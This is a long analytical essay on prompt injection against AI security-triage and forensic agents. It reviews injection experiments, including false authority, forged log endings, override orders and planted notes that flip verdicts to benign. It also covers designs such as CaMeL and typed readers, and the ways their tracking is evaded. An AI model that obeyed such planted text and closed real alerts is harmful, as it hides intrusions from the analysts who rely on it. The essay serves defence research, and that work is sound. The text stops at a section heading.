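Nearly all of these tests measure whether the model carries out an injected task. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) describes an attack that changes verdicts without one. It adds false criteria to the data, such as a claim that only emails with links now count as spam, followed by reasoning that applies them. The model still classifies emails as instructed but reaches the wrong label. Across three classification tasks, the attack flipped 47% to 59% of correct verdicts under StruQ and 15% to 55% under SecAlign. Attacks designed to replace the task were usually much less successful. The planted note in the invented incident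 works much like the false criteria, because it gives the agent a reason to close the alert.

False statements don't always mislead models, though. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. Perhaps this is because the models could assess the code directly, whereas nothing in a single log entry would disprove a claim about an approved test.

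### Forty-eight combinations

Pandey and Bhujang tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with every combination of four kinds of injection, three tasks and four defences. For each combination they generated 200 log entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. The malicious entries imitated common attacks such as SQL injection, password guessing and scanning. A program added planted text to one randomly chosen field of each malicious entry, always a field that an outsider could write. The injections were of these kinds:

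- **Direct override:** an order to disregard earlier instructions.
- **False authority:** a claim that a security administrator or team leader has cleared the entry.
- **Forged structure:** an imitation of the end of the log, followed by a false verdict.
- **Obfuscated text:** an instruction with a prefix that makes it look encoded. The words after the prefix were plain English, so the results don't show how the model would handle instructions that really were encoded.

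The model labelled a log entry, summarised it or recommended a response. An attack on the label succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. An attack on the summary succeeded if the model accepted the planted text, left out the attack or wrongly concluded that the entry was harmless. An attack on the recommendation succeeded if the model recommended no action or discouraged escalation.

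With no defence, the application joined the fields into one message. All three defences put tags around each field and included a warning that the contents were untrusted. One used only the tags and warning, and another added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The third left out the filter and restricted the output to a fixed label or a prewritten sentence.

Averaged over all tasks and injections, success fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with tags and the filter, and 11.8% with tags and restricted output. Those averages include two kinds of injection that hardly ever worked. Obfuscated text failed every time, and direct overrides never succeeded more than 15% of the time. The other two kinds did much better:

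| Attack success | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

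For these two kinds alone, the averages are 50.5%, 33.2%, 22.5% and 23.5%. Restricted output's small overall lead over the filter therefore comes from direct overrides, which an attacker would have little reason to use. The filter also seems to have made overrides more effective in summaries, where their success rate rose from 5% with tags alone to 15%. It may have removed the phrase that the model had learned to treat as suspect but left the false verdict in place, though the paper doesn't examine this. The reported margin of error for the main results is 7 to 9 percentage points, so many of the smaller differences in the table may be chance.

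Tags did little against forged structure. In the paper's example, the forged closing tag doesn't even have the same name as the tags around the field. A parser would treat the mismatched tag as an error or as plain text, but a language model isn't bound by such a rule and may interpret the tag as the end of the log.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer a possible mechanism. They trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal state whether it represents text as coming from the user, a tool or another source. When they put text in a user's style inside tool tags, the classifiers still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's. A plain statement that the text came from the user had a similar effect. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% for those the classifiers scored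 as least like a user's request to 70% for those scored as most like one. False authority and forged structure may well exploit the same confusion, although Ye and colleagues tested other models and used attacks that contained commands.

The placement of the logs may have made the attacks more effective. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. Pandey and Bhujang describe putting the undefended logs in the user message, so the model had no cue to rank them below the user's own words. An agent that receives its logs as tool results might resist better, though the tests on AgentDojo suggest that this would not be enough against an attacker who adapts.

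### What a summary can leave out

Summaries were the most vulnerable output under every defence. A label has only a few possible values, but a summary is free text that can leave out evidence, so an attack can succeed by omission. Without a defence, forged structure spoiled 96% of summaries, yet a separate count found no explicit benign labels. A monitor that searched for such labels would have missed almost every successful attack.

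The one summary Pandey and Bhujang print doesn't fit this well. The model described a log entry containing an obvious SQL injection attempt as routine traffic and added that it had been "classified as benign", which looks like an explicit benign label. They don't say how they scored free text, which makes the exact 96% less reliable, but a scoring mistake is unlikely to account for the whole gap between summaries and labels.

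Restricted output reduced the figure to 38%. The model could no longer write the attacker's story in its own words, but it could still choose a prewritten summary that made the attack look harmless.

### Why restricted labels did worse

In the labelling task, the false-authority injection succeeded 15% of the time with tags alone and 33% of the time with tags and restricted output. Adding the restriction raised the number of malicious entries labelled benign from 18 to about 40 out of 120, a difference too large to be explained by chance alone. The injection's success rate for advice also rose, from 11% to 20%.

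Pandey and Bhujang say the false claim still reaches the model because the restriction acts only after the model has written its answer. They add that when the model faces a "binary choice", its deference to the claimed authority leads it to choose benign more often than it would with the filter. This could explain why restricted output did worse than the filter, which damages the claim before the model reads it, but not why it did worse than tags alone, which also leave the claim intact.

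The explanation also conflicts with their description of the defence. If software restricts the answer after the model gives it, the restriction can't affect how the model judges the entry. They ran the model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, so the same tagged prompt should have produced nearly the same answers in both tests. They also list three labels (benign, suspicious and malicious), so the choice wasn't binary.

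The software may have turned cautious answers into benign ones, but that probably doesn't explain all 22 extra failures. The model reportedly downgraded fewer than 8% of malicious entries in any labelling test. If "downgraded" means that the model called them suspicious, it did this to at most nine entries with tags alone.

Two other explanations seem more likely. The software may have misread some answers. For example, if the model wrote that an entry claimed to be benign but contained an attack, a program that looked for the first label would record "benign". Or the restricted test may have used a different prompt, perhaps one that asked for a single word and so kept the model from examining the claim before answering. That would make the paper's account of a changed judgement more plausible, but it would also mean that the restriction did not act only after the model had answered. Applying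 the restriction to the saved answers from the test with tags alone could settle the question.

Restricted labels still keep the attacker's wording out of the report, so the next analyst or agent doesn't read it there. A company that uses them should include a "needs review" label and have the software choose it whenever an answer is unclear. Otherwise, the software can turn an unclear answer into a benign verdict that looks confident.

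### How far the results reach

GPT-4o mini is old and small by current standards, and newer models may resist these particular texts. Pandey and Bhujang found that such results date quickly. Their simulated analyst, built from earlier research, predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time in the labelling task with no defence in place, but the real model never followed one.

The attacks were also fixed in advance. The attacker didn't know the prompt and couldn't revise the text after a failure, so someone who practised first could probably do better than the table shows.

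The logs were synthetic, and a real logging system might cut off a planted text or change its characters. The model also had no tools. Pandey and Bhujang expect agents with tools to be easier to attack, which is probably right for harmful actions. For verdicts, tools could make attacks easier or harder, since an agent that can search might look for the approved test and find no record of it. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the 80 harmless entries, so a defence that made the model treat every entry as suspicious would score very well in this table.

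### Provenance, escaping and cited fields

The authors conclude that an application should not present an attacker's words in the same way as a developer's instructions. A strict way to do this is to use separate models for planning and reading. The authors' own recommendations, which they did not test, also suit an ordinary log analyst.

They first recommend keeping a record of where each field came from, called its provenance, as the data moves through the system. When the model gives its verdict on the 02:14 alert, and when an analyst reads that verdict, that record should still show that a visitor wrote the browser identifier.

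Escaping raw field content extends the old remedy for forged log entries to other special characters. If the application replaces each angle bracket in a field with a code, a planted closing tag no longer matches a real one. This is easy and worth doing, but the successful example against summaries worked without tags, using only line breaks and plain words to mark the end of the logs. Escaping the line breaks would put everything on one line but leave the false verdict readable.

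The advice about cited fields is more promising. The model has to name the fields that support any benign verdict, so for the 02:14 alert it might return this:

```json
{
  "verdict": "benign",
  "reason": "approved security test",
  "evidence": ["web_log.browser_identifier"]
}
```

Ordinary software can look up who wrote that field, find that it was the visitor, and send the alert to an analyst instead of closing it. This works even if the model treats the note as fact. However, a misled model might instead cite the response code, which the server did write. A 404 only shows that one request found no file, so it doesn't support the claim about a test.

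Pandey and Bhujang therefore want explicit, machine-checkable evidence to support any advice to take no action. In this incident, that could be an entry in the company's calendar of security tests that covers the scanning address and the time of the scan. The software, rather than the model, would look for the entry and keep the alert open if there was none, whatever the model recommended. For the most serious alerts, Pandey and Bhujang would have a person decide, using the model's output only as advice.

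## Planning without reading the logs: CaMeL and related designs

Pandey and Bhujang's strict option was to give planning and reading to separate models, so that the model choosing the tool calls never receives the planted note. Several research groups have built agents this way, and the best known design is CaMeL (unrelated to Camel, an entry in a forensic contest). These designs are good at stopping action hijacks but much less effective against false verdicts. They are also awkward to use in investigations, where people usually choose the next search after seeing what the last one found.

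### Patterns that fit an investigation

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six patterns for building agents that resist injected text. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each pattern limits what the agent can do to make it safer. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

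In the action-selector pattern, the model turns a request into one of a fixed set of tool calls and never sees the result. If an analyst types "show me jsmith's sign-ins since yesterday", the model picks the prepared search and fills in the name, and the rows go straight to the analyst. Because the model never reads the logs, text in them can't influence it, but it also can't investigate.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a list of tool calls before it reads any data, and ordinary software then restricts the agent to that list. An injection can't add a call, but it can change the content passed to one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that plans to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't redirect the email, because the plan already names the recipient, but it can rewrite the message. Even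 a short list can permit too much, since an agent that may only find and move files could still move sensitive ones to a public network drive.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. The quarantined model's answers are stored in variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool by name without seeing their contents.

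Map-reduce, a simpler related design, assigns a separate reader to each document and lets it return only a limited answer, such as yes or no. With one reader per log entry, the planted note could corrupt the answer for its own entry but not for the others. However, no reader would see patterns across entries. Three hundred failed sign-ins together look like password guessing, but each one alone looks like a typing mistake, so ordinary software would have to count them.

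### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in the dual LLM pattern and introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reader extracts the address, but an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The planner's program then runs exactly as written and sends the document to the attacker.

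CaMeL deals with this by keeping track of where each value came from. A task goes through four stages:

1. The planner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. When the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the reader, which has no tools and must return a value of the type that the program asked for.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records which sources and earlier values each new value came from, and who may see it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these records capabilities.
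4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' records against a policy for that tool. The policy can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

In Bob's case, the policy for sending email could require a known recipient. The interpreter would detect that the address came from the notes and, if the recipient was unfamiliar, prompt the user.

The planner writes code to process a tool's results before it sees any, so it must know their form in advance. To test CaMeL in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to give every tool a full description of its results. For tools reached through MCP, the optional output schema is therefore almost necessary.

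Reading the logs is easier than planning the investigation, so a smaller model can do it, perhaps on the company's own machines. In that case the planner's provider never receives the logs, which is useful when they contain employees' movements and customers' addresses.

### The 02:14 alert under CaMeL

Suppose an analyst asks the agent to find the address behind the 02:14 scan, check whether anyone signed in from it, and block it if so. The web application's error report gives the address in the middle of a sentence, so the program needs the reader to extract it. A simplified program might look like this:

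```python
report = get_error_report(alert="A-0214")
address = ask_reader(
    "Which network address sent the request?",
    report,
    output_type=IPAddress,
)
signins = search_signins_by_address(address=address, hours_back=24)
if len(signins) > 0:
    block_address(address=address)
```

As the program runs, the interpreter builds up a record of this kind:

| Value | Source | Can the company trust it? |
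|---|---|---|
| `"A-0214"` | The analyst's request | Yes |
| `report` | The error log, including text from the visitor | No |
| `address` | `report`, through the reader | No |
| `signins` | The SIEM, searched with `address` | Only in part: the company's systems wrote the rows, but an untrusted value selected them |

The company could write these policies for the last two tools:

```python
def search_signins_by_address_policy(address):
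    return ALLOW

def block_address_policy(address):
    if came_from_trusted_source(address):
        return ALLOW
    return DENY
```

The search goes ahead and the block doesn't. The analyst can still read the original record and block the address by hand.

Suppose the error report contains the planted note, and the note fools the reader completely. The engineer's account is safe, because the program has no line that disables an account and the reader has no tools. The worst the reader can do is return a wrong address. If that address belonged to the gateway employees use to connect from home, blocking it would lock them all out, which is why the policy is strict about blocking. Searching for the wrong address does less damage, but the search could come back empty and leave the analyst believing that the scanner never got in.

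*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) states the general rule that a policy should govern which source may fill which field of a decision, as well as which operations the agent may perform. Here, a log may supply the address to search for, but the address to block must come from the analyst, or perhaps from the field where the firewall records the connection's real source. A company would also want a stricter rule for searches sent outside its own systems, such as lookups at a reputation service.

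### How much a typed value can carry

An output type limits how much information an attacker can pass through the reader. A field with *k* possible values can carry at most log₂(*k*) bits, where one bit is a choice between two possibilities.

| Reader's answer | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Malicious, benign or uncertain | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| One of 40 accounts in the incident | 40 | 5.3 bits |
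| An IPv4 network address | 4.3 billion | 32 bits |
| 200 characters of ordinary text | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,314 bits |

A choice among three labels carries at most 1.6 bits, which is too little to convey a command. Identifying one of 5,000 employees would take about 12.3 bits, even without specifying what should happen to that person. Two hundred characters, however, are enough for a convincing instruction.

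Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) build agents on this principle in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Their design is more permissive than CaMeL because the planner sees the reader's answers, but those answers can only be whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values or choices from a fixed list. In their shopping agent, the planner never sees a product review, and the reader instead scores each review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is.

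Many small values can together carry a lot of information. Three-way labels for 50 log entries carry up to 79 bits. A list of 100 whole numbers between 0 and 255 carries up to 800 bits, enough to spell out a sentence if the planner decodes the numbers as letters. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for this reason. In principle, a single whole number with no upper limit can also encode a sentence. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), a similar design for agents that browse the web, requires a minimum and maximum for every number.

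The calculation measures how much information an attacker can get through, not how much harm it can do. One bit is enough to change "malicious" to "benign", and Pandey and Bhujang's planted texts did so even when the model could only choose a label. Jacob and colleagues rule such attacks out of scope because false information misleads the agent without changing its task. That is reasonable for a shopping agent, where a fake review leads at worst to a bad purchase. But the purpose of triage is to produce the label, so excluding these attacks leaves out a large part of the problem.

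The company could guard against this by requiring a matching entry in its calendar of approved tests before an alert can be closed. CaMeL's interpreter could enforce that policy because it already tracks where each value came from.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, whose 97 ordinary tasks cover office work, banking, team chat and travel. The results below come from other teams that re-ran CaMeL with their own models and settings.

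*SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack. SecureClaw's own design, which keeps the usual agent loop, let 4 attacks through and completed 59 tasks. The comparison comes from a rival system's developers, and the adapter may have caused CaMeL to fail some tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues used newer models and split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents. They set no policies, so their figures show what the separation of planning from reading achieves without help from policies. Each rate is based on 949 attacks:

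| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The strongest models already resisted most of AgentDojo's attacks, so CaMeL had little left to prevent. CaMeL is still useful because those attacks are fixed, and Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers who revise their texts succeed far more often. A revised text can still fool the model that reads it, but it doesn't reach the planner.

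The separation makes agents somewhat less capable. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, such as finding the sensors that might reveal an overheating compressor. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Stronger models seem to write better plans, so this loss may keep shrinking. Ilia Shumailov, who helped create CaMeL, co-wrote the paper, though its main finding is a weakness in CaMeL.

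Adding policy checks further reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, saw a similar fall with their own design, which plans first and then checks every flow of data. The checks stopped all the AgentDojo attacks they tried but cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. They usually blocked a legitimate task because it needed to use a value from an untrusted source in an action that required a trusted one.

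An investigation might lose less, because most of its calls are searches and the company can let searches accept untrusted values, as in the policy above. The strict rules would then apply mainly to blocking, disabling and closing, where a person should probably be involved anyway.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found that CaMeL with GPT-4o used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. *Kairos* (2026) attributes nearly the same figures to CaMeL's developers. The extra tokens noticeably raise costs for a company that triages thousands of alerts a day.

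Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection. In a passage Willison quotes, they say that someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and that users who face constant requests for approval may start to accept them all. Willison calls CaMeL the first defence he has seen with a claim to strong guarantees, but he is nervous about ordinary users having to think about policies. A security team is better placed than most users to write policies, though it would need one for every tool its agent can call.

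None of these tests involved a security investigation, and such a test may not exist yet. We can therefore only infer how well CaMeL would investigate an intrusion.

### Where the tracking fails

Provenance is hard to track once a model has processed a text. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that conventional tracking follows exact values through a program, whereas a model may summarise hostile text, translate it or let it influence a later choice. CaMeL takes the coarse but sensible approach of treating everything the reader returns as coming from the text the reader was given, whether or not the planted words had any effect. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes several other systems that track influence in finer detail, including one that checks whether untrusted sources affected a sensitive argument.

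The interpreter can also lose track in ordinary code. Garby and colleagues show this with a program that leaks a bank balance, and the same flaw could close an alert. In this made-up example, `looks_like_test` is the reader's answer to whether the scan was an approved test:

```python
close = True
keep_open = True
if looks_like_test:
    keep_open = False
if keep_open:
    close = False
if close:
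    close_alert("A-0214")
```

If the note persuades the reader to answer yes, the program sets `keep_open` to false, and the interpreter marks `keep_open` as untrusted. The program then skips the line that would have set `close` to false, so `close` stays true and the interpreter never marks it as untrusted. The policy therefore allows the alert to close, even though the attacker's note caused the closure. If the program had closed the alert directly under `if looks_like_test`, the interpreter would have detected the note's influence. A planner would rarely write such roundabout code, but a security guarantee shouldn't depend on how the planner writes its code.

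Garby and colleagues found another leak in the loop that retries a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret value, and enough retries can reveal the whole value. Their remedy is a small programming language in which every value carries a label, with a computer-checked proof that the labels work as intended. Attacks on an agent written in this language succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off.

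The weakness that Peters-Gill and colleagues found arises when one agent gives work to another. They asked a coordinating agent to summarize job applicants' records and send the summary to a coworker on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which included a planted instruction, and a notification agent was to send the summary. Each agent used CaMeL, and the planners of the coordinating and database agents never saw the instruction. But the coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step to email an outside address. All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in their AgentDojo tests worked this way.

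They call this boundary laundering. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message the receiving planner may read and a set of variables it may not. The interpreter rejects any message containing text that came from a tool. With this change, no attacks succeeded for any of the five models, but performance on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average. A company with one agent for triage and another for response would need something similar, because otherwise the triage report could carry the planted note to the agent that can disable accounts.

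CaMeL also trusts the tool descriptions that its planner reads, so the poisoned description in Microsoft's invoice example would reach the planner before any log was read. SPA has an optional mode in which the planner works from made-up descriptions of the tools it needs, and software later matches them to real tools. Failed matches were that mode's main limitation, so keeping a reviewed copy of each tool definition is probably easier for most companies.

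### When the next step depends on the last

A fixed plan, like a fixed set of search tools, can't follow leads that nobody anticipated. For example, jsmith's unfamiliar address may lead to other accounts, and one of those to an email rule that nobody had thought to check. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) also argue that nobody can know in advance which files or logs an agent will need for debugging. Even a harmless fault, such as a renamed data source, can break a plan that the agent isn't allowed to change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge, in their example of an agent that queries databases, that the planner can't judge whether the results are enough to answer the question if it never sees them.

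A fixed program can still do more than a fixed list of searches. It can loop over every account that used the address, look up each one's recent email rules, and search further only if it finds any. The planner can write this program without a list of the accounts, because the interpreter fills them in. But the program can only take the kinds of steps the planner included. If the intruder had registered a new phone for jsmith's login codes instead of creating an email rule, a program with no search for new phones would miss it.

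This may be tolerable for common alerts. Companies already write playbooks for password theft or web scans, and a planner could turn one into a program with many branches. It is harder to accept for unusual intrusions, which are the kind companies most want help with.

AgentDojo hardly tests this weakness. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks that all require such changes and average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent did, which Li, Wen and colleagues attribute to CaMeL's reliance on its initial plan.

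Their tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page with an instruction to log in first. Logs contain such pointers too. For example, an error message may refer to another file for details, and an investigator would open it. A CaMeL planner never receives the message, so it opens the file only if its program already allows for that.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a failure that is harder to notice. In several maintenance tasks, an agent couldn't get data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one. The program didn't check for this and continued. In an investigation, the agent could search Tuesday's logs for an intrusion that happened on Monday and report that it found nothing. A planner can prevent this by including a date check in the program, if it anticipates the problem.

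Hostile text can also influence which branch the program takes, an effect that researchers call branch steering. It can't add a branch, but if an existing one closes the alert when the reader recognises an approved test, the planted note only has to make the reader classify the activity as an approved test. The policy for closing alerts therefore has to cover such branches too.

### Ways to loosen the plan

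Xiang and colleagues accept that agents need to replan, and want to control what can influence the new plan. They would let a model judge whether a change is safe, but give it only narrow, structured information, such as the proposed step, and never raw text from the environment. An investigating agent could apply this by working in rounds. After each round, the software would give the planner the number of sign-ins it found, the attack type the reader selected from a list of eight, and the reader's label for the activity (malicious, benign or uncertain). The planner would then choose the next searches.

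If software produces the count from the company's own records, the attacker can influence only the other two fields. These allow 24 combinations (4.6 bits) per round, or about 8 million sequences over five rounds. An attacker can therefore steer the search considerably, but cannot write an instruction. With read-only tools, the worst result is a search of the wrong places.

*ActGuard* (2026) loosens the plan further. At each step, its model chooses an action and predicts which tools it might reasonably use next. If the next action needs a tool outside that prediction, the system considers the mismatch when it audits the action before running it. This suits an open-ended investigation better than a full plan does. However, the model reads results as it works, so the audit has to catch harmful actions from an agent that the planted note may already have misled.

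SPA keeps the strict plan but lets a task use results from earlier ones. It stores each result with a label for its origin and shows later planners only a description of it. On the morning after the incident, an analyst might ask whether the addresses from the scan had come back. The planner would receive a description of the stored list and could write a program that searches for each address, without seeing the list or any text stored beside it. In Girrens and Wang's tests with the strict checks on, later tasks retrieved the stored result they needed 89.9% of the time. The agent still makes only one plan per question, so the analyst has to decide what to ask next.

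People can also review free-text answers when a typed answer isn't enough. In the web-browsing design, an agent that can't solve a task with numbers and fixed choices may ask the reader for free text. The user sees the question, the text that the reader examined and the proposed answer, and can approve, change or reject the answer before it reaches the planner. An analyst could likewise review an odd browser identifier that might name an attacker's tool. A company should keep such requests rare so that analysts continue to read them.

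Xiang and colleagues argue that some cases are ambiguous enough to require human judgement however good the model is. If the calendar has no entry for the 02:14 scan, whether it was an approved test may be one of those cases. The analyst can phone the security team to ask, using a number that did not come from the log.

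## Forensic agents without a shell: the Find Evil contest

A CaMeL planner would be awkward to use for examining a hacked computer because it never reads the evidence. In 2026, several hundred teams of programmers and security practitioners worked on a simpler design for forensics, which involves examining copies of a computer's disk and memory to work out what happened on it. Most of their agents read the evidence directly but cannot change it. In the winning entry, software also rejects any finding that doesn't cite a source.

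### Protocol SIFT

The teams started from Protocol SIFT, an experiment by the security training organisation SANS Institute. SANS distributes the SIFT Workstation, a free system with more than 200 forensic tools, whose commands are long and easy to mistype. Rob T. Lee, head of research at SANS, connected the tools to Claude Code so that an analyst could ask for results in plain words. In *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, Lee describes a search for hidden processes in a copy of a computer's memory. The agent lists the processes with two different tools, notices that process 2500 appears in only one of the lists, finds that it is connected to an outside address, and extracts its code. Lee says this took 12 minutes instead of 90.

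He also demonstrated the agent on stage at the RSA Conference, where it analysed a compromised computer's C drive in 14 minutes and 27 seconds. SANS Institute's *Two Words That Changed Cybersecurity* (2026) compares this with a week or longer by hand, while the institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone* compares it with a day of an analyst's work. Neither reports how many errors the agent made, and SANS admitted at the contest's launch that Protocol SIFT hallucinated more than the team would like.

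One cause is the length of forensic tools' output. In *find-evil*, an account of his own contest entry, Vobbili describes an agent skimming 50,000 lines for suspicious addresses and domains. It may copy 185.220.101.5 as 185.220.101.50, or mistake PowerShell, an ordinary part of Windows, for the malware. Lee's rule against such errors is that the model may choose the tools, but established forensic programs must produce the evidence. This keeps the model from guessing at raw bytes, but the model still has to read the programs' output correctly. Lee accepts that the rule reduces the risk without removing it, and tells analysts to compare the agent's summary with the raw output.

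SANS Institute's *Find Evil!* describes Protocol SIFT as a framework that connects agents to the tools through MCP. Vobbili, who built on it, found a looser setup consisting of Claude Code, a file of instructions, a permissions file and five sets of written procedures. The permissions file can block some commands, but the agent still works in a terminal. Lee called a talk about the project *I Gave Claude Code R00t on the DFIR SIFT Workstation*. Root is the administrator's account, which lets an agent change almost any file on the machine.

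### Forbidding a change and making it impossible

An examiner has to be able to show that the evidence is unchanged. Examiners usually compute a hash of the disk copy before and after the work, because changing even one file alters the hash. An agent with a shell could change the copy by accident, for instance by mounting it in a way that lets Windows or Linux update the records on it.

A designer can try to prevent this in several ways, which differ in what happens when the model attempts a change anyway:

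| Protection | If the model tries to delete a file | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to alter evidence | The command runs | The model's obedience |
| A shell, with writes blocked by the operating system | The operating system refuses | A complete list of protected files, and no way for the agent to gain more rights |
| Typed tools without a shell | No tool can carry out the request | Tools that do only what their names suggest |

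AppliedIR, a forensic agent project, lets the model run shell commands, but the operating system blocks any command that would write to the agent's own settings and rules, however the model words it. The project also marks its case files as read-only after each write, which its documentation calls a "speed bump".

The contest brief, which Mentra Talent Events' *FIND EVIL!* reproduces, favours typed tools. A server would offer functions that read particular Windows records, such as `get_amcache()` and `extract_mft_timeline()`, instead of a general `execute_shell_cmd`. According to the brief, the agent then "physically cannot run destructive commands". Entrants could still rely on instructions to the model, but they had to report what happened when it didn't follow them.

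"Physically" is a little too strong, because a typed tool is still a program and can have bugs. Suppose a tool opens files by appending the path the model supplies to `/evidence/`. A path that begins with `../` leads out of the evidence folder, so the model could open files elsewhere on the machine. This is path traversal. In command injection, the tool pastes a filename into a shell command, and a semicolon in the name starts a second command, which gives the agent a shell. Careful code prevents both by checking where a path leads and by passing the filename to the program separately from the command. Schema validation alone would catch them only if the field's pattern excluded such characters.

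### What the judges attacked

SANS opened the Find Evil contest in April 2026 and received 291 submissions by the June deadline. Ninety working incident responders judged the 123 that met the entry requirements, producing 1,775 evaluations, or about 14 per entry. The scoring criteria SANS had announced included accuracy, the handling of hallucinations, safeguards built into the software, and the quality of the records.

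In the first round, the judges ran the entries on case data. In the next, they tried to make the agents alter the systems under investigation, using direct tampering, path traversal and command injection. Before the SANS Institute named the winners, judges also ran the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen and traced findings back to the original records. *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (SANS Institute, 2026) calls all 1,775 evaluations "tests" and gives the impression that each involved an attack, but the results page attributes them to the first round.

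SANS concluded that almost all of the 123 entries blocked attempts to alter evidence, and that protections in code achieved this, which instructions could not be trusted to do. It called this a "solved-problem milestone". The announcement also says that with fabrication "effectively ruled out", judges could compare the entries on how thoroughly they investigated.

The first conclusion is plausible, and an evaluation by 90 outsiders is much better evidence than a vendor's own demonstration. But SANS reports neither the number of attacks nor their success rate. The brief had also told entrants which architecture was soundest, and the entry requirements removed more than half of the submissions, so the near-unanimous result partly reflects how entries were selected. Comparing the two approaches would require attacking the same agent in the same ways with and without a shell.

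There was also no rubric for grading an autonomous forensic investigation, according to a broadcast announcement by SANS Institute (2026), so the judges devised their own checks, and several wrote programs to test the entries. Using different checks probably exposed more kinds of flaws than a fixed script would have, but it makes the scores harder to compare.

SANS's list of attacks doesn't include planting text in the evidence, so those attacks don't show whether a note that an intruder left in a seized file could persuade an agent that no intrusion took place.

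### Mulder's closed set of tools

Caleb Evans, an AI engineer with no background in security, won first place with Mulder. It takes a folder of evidence, such as disk copies, memory copies and recorded network traffic, and investigates it in five phases:

1. It lists the evidence and works out which computers it came from.
2. It runs suitable forensic tools on each computer's evidence and stores the results in a searchable database.
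3. It compares events across computers and drafts findings.
4. It challenges those findings, looks for evidence against them, and checks for tools or sources it has overlooked.
5. It writes the report.

According to *mulder*, Evans's documentation on PyPI, the site that distributes the program, the agent uses more than 35 forensic programs through over 140 typed operations. Mulder disables all the tools that come with Claude Code, including those for running commands, reading and editing files, and searching the web. The model can therefore read evidence only through the typed operations, and every call is recorded. Reading a file doesn't change it, but if the model could open evidence directly, it could base a finding on something that never appeared in Mulder's log, and nobody could trace the finding back to its source.

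Between phases, software also checks whether the agent has indexed enough sources, submitted findings and run the required audits. If not, it sends the agent back, up to a limited number of times. These checks catch an agent that stops early, but they can't measure the quality of its work. Checking for findings might even encourage the agent to submit weak ones on a computer where nothing happened.

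An investigator can provide background, such as a suspect account or the date of the breach, by putting a file called `MULDER.md` in the evidence folder. Mulder includes the file's text in every phase. Keeping this file with the evidence is convenient but risky. If the investigator copied loose files from a hacked computer straight into that folder, Mulder could presumably treat an intruder's file with the same name as the investigator's own briefing. A separate folder for instructions would avoid the problem.

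### One finding through the evidence check

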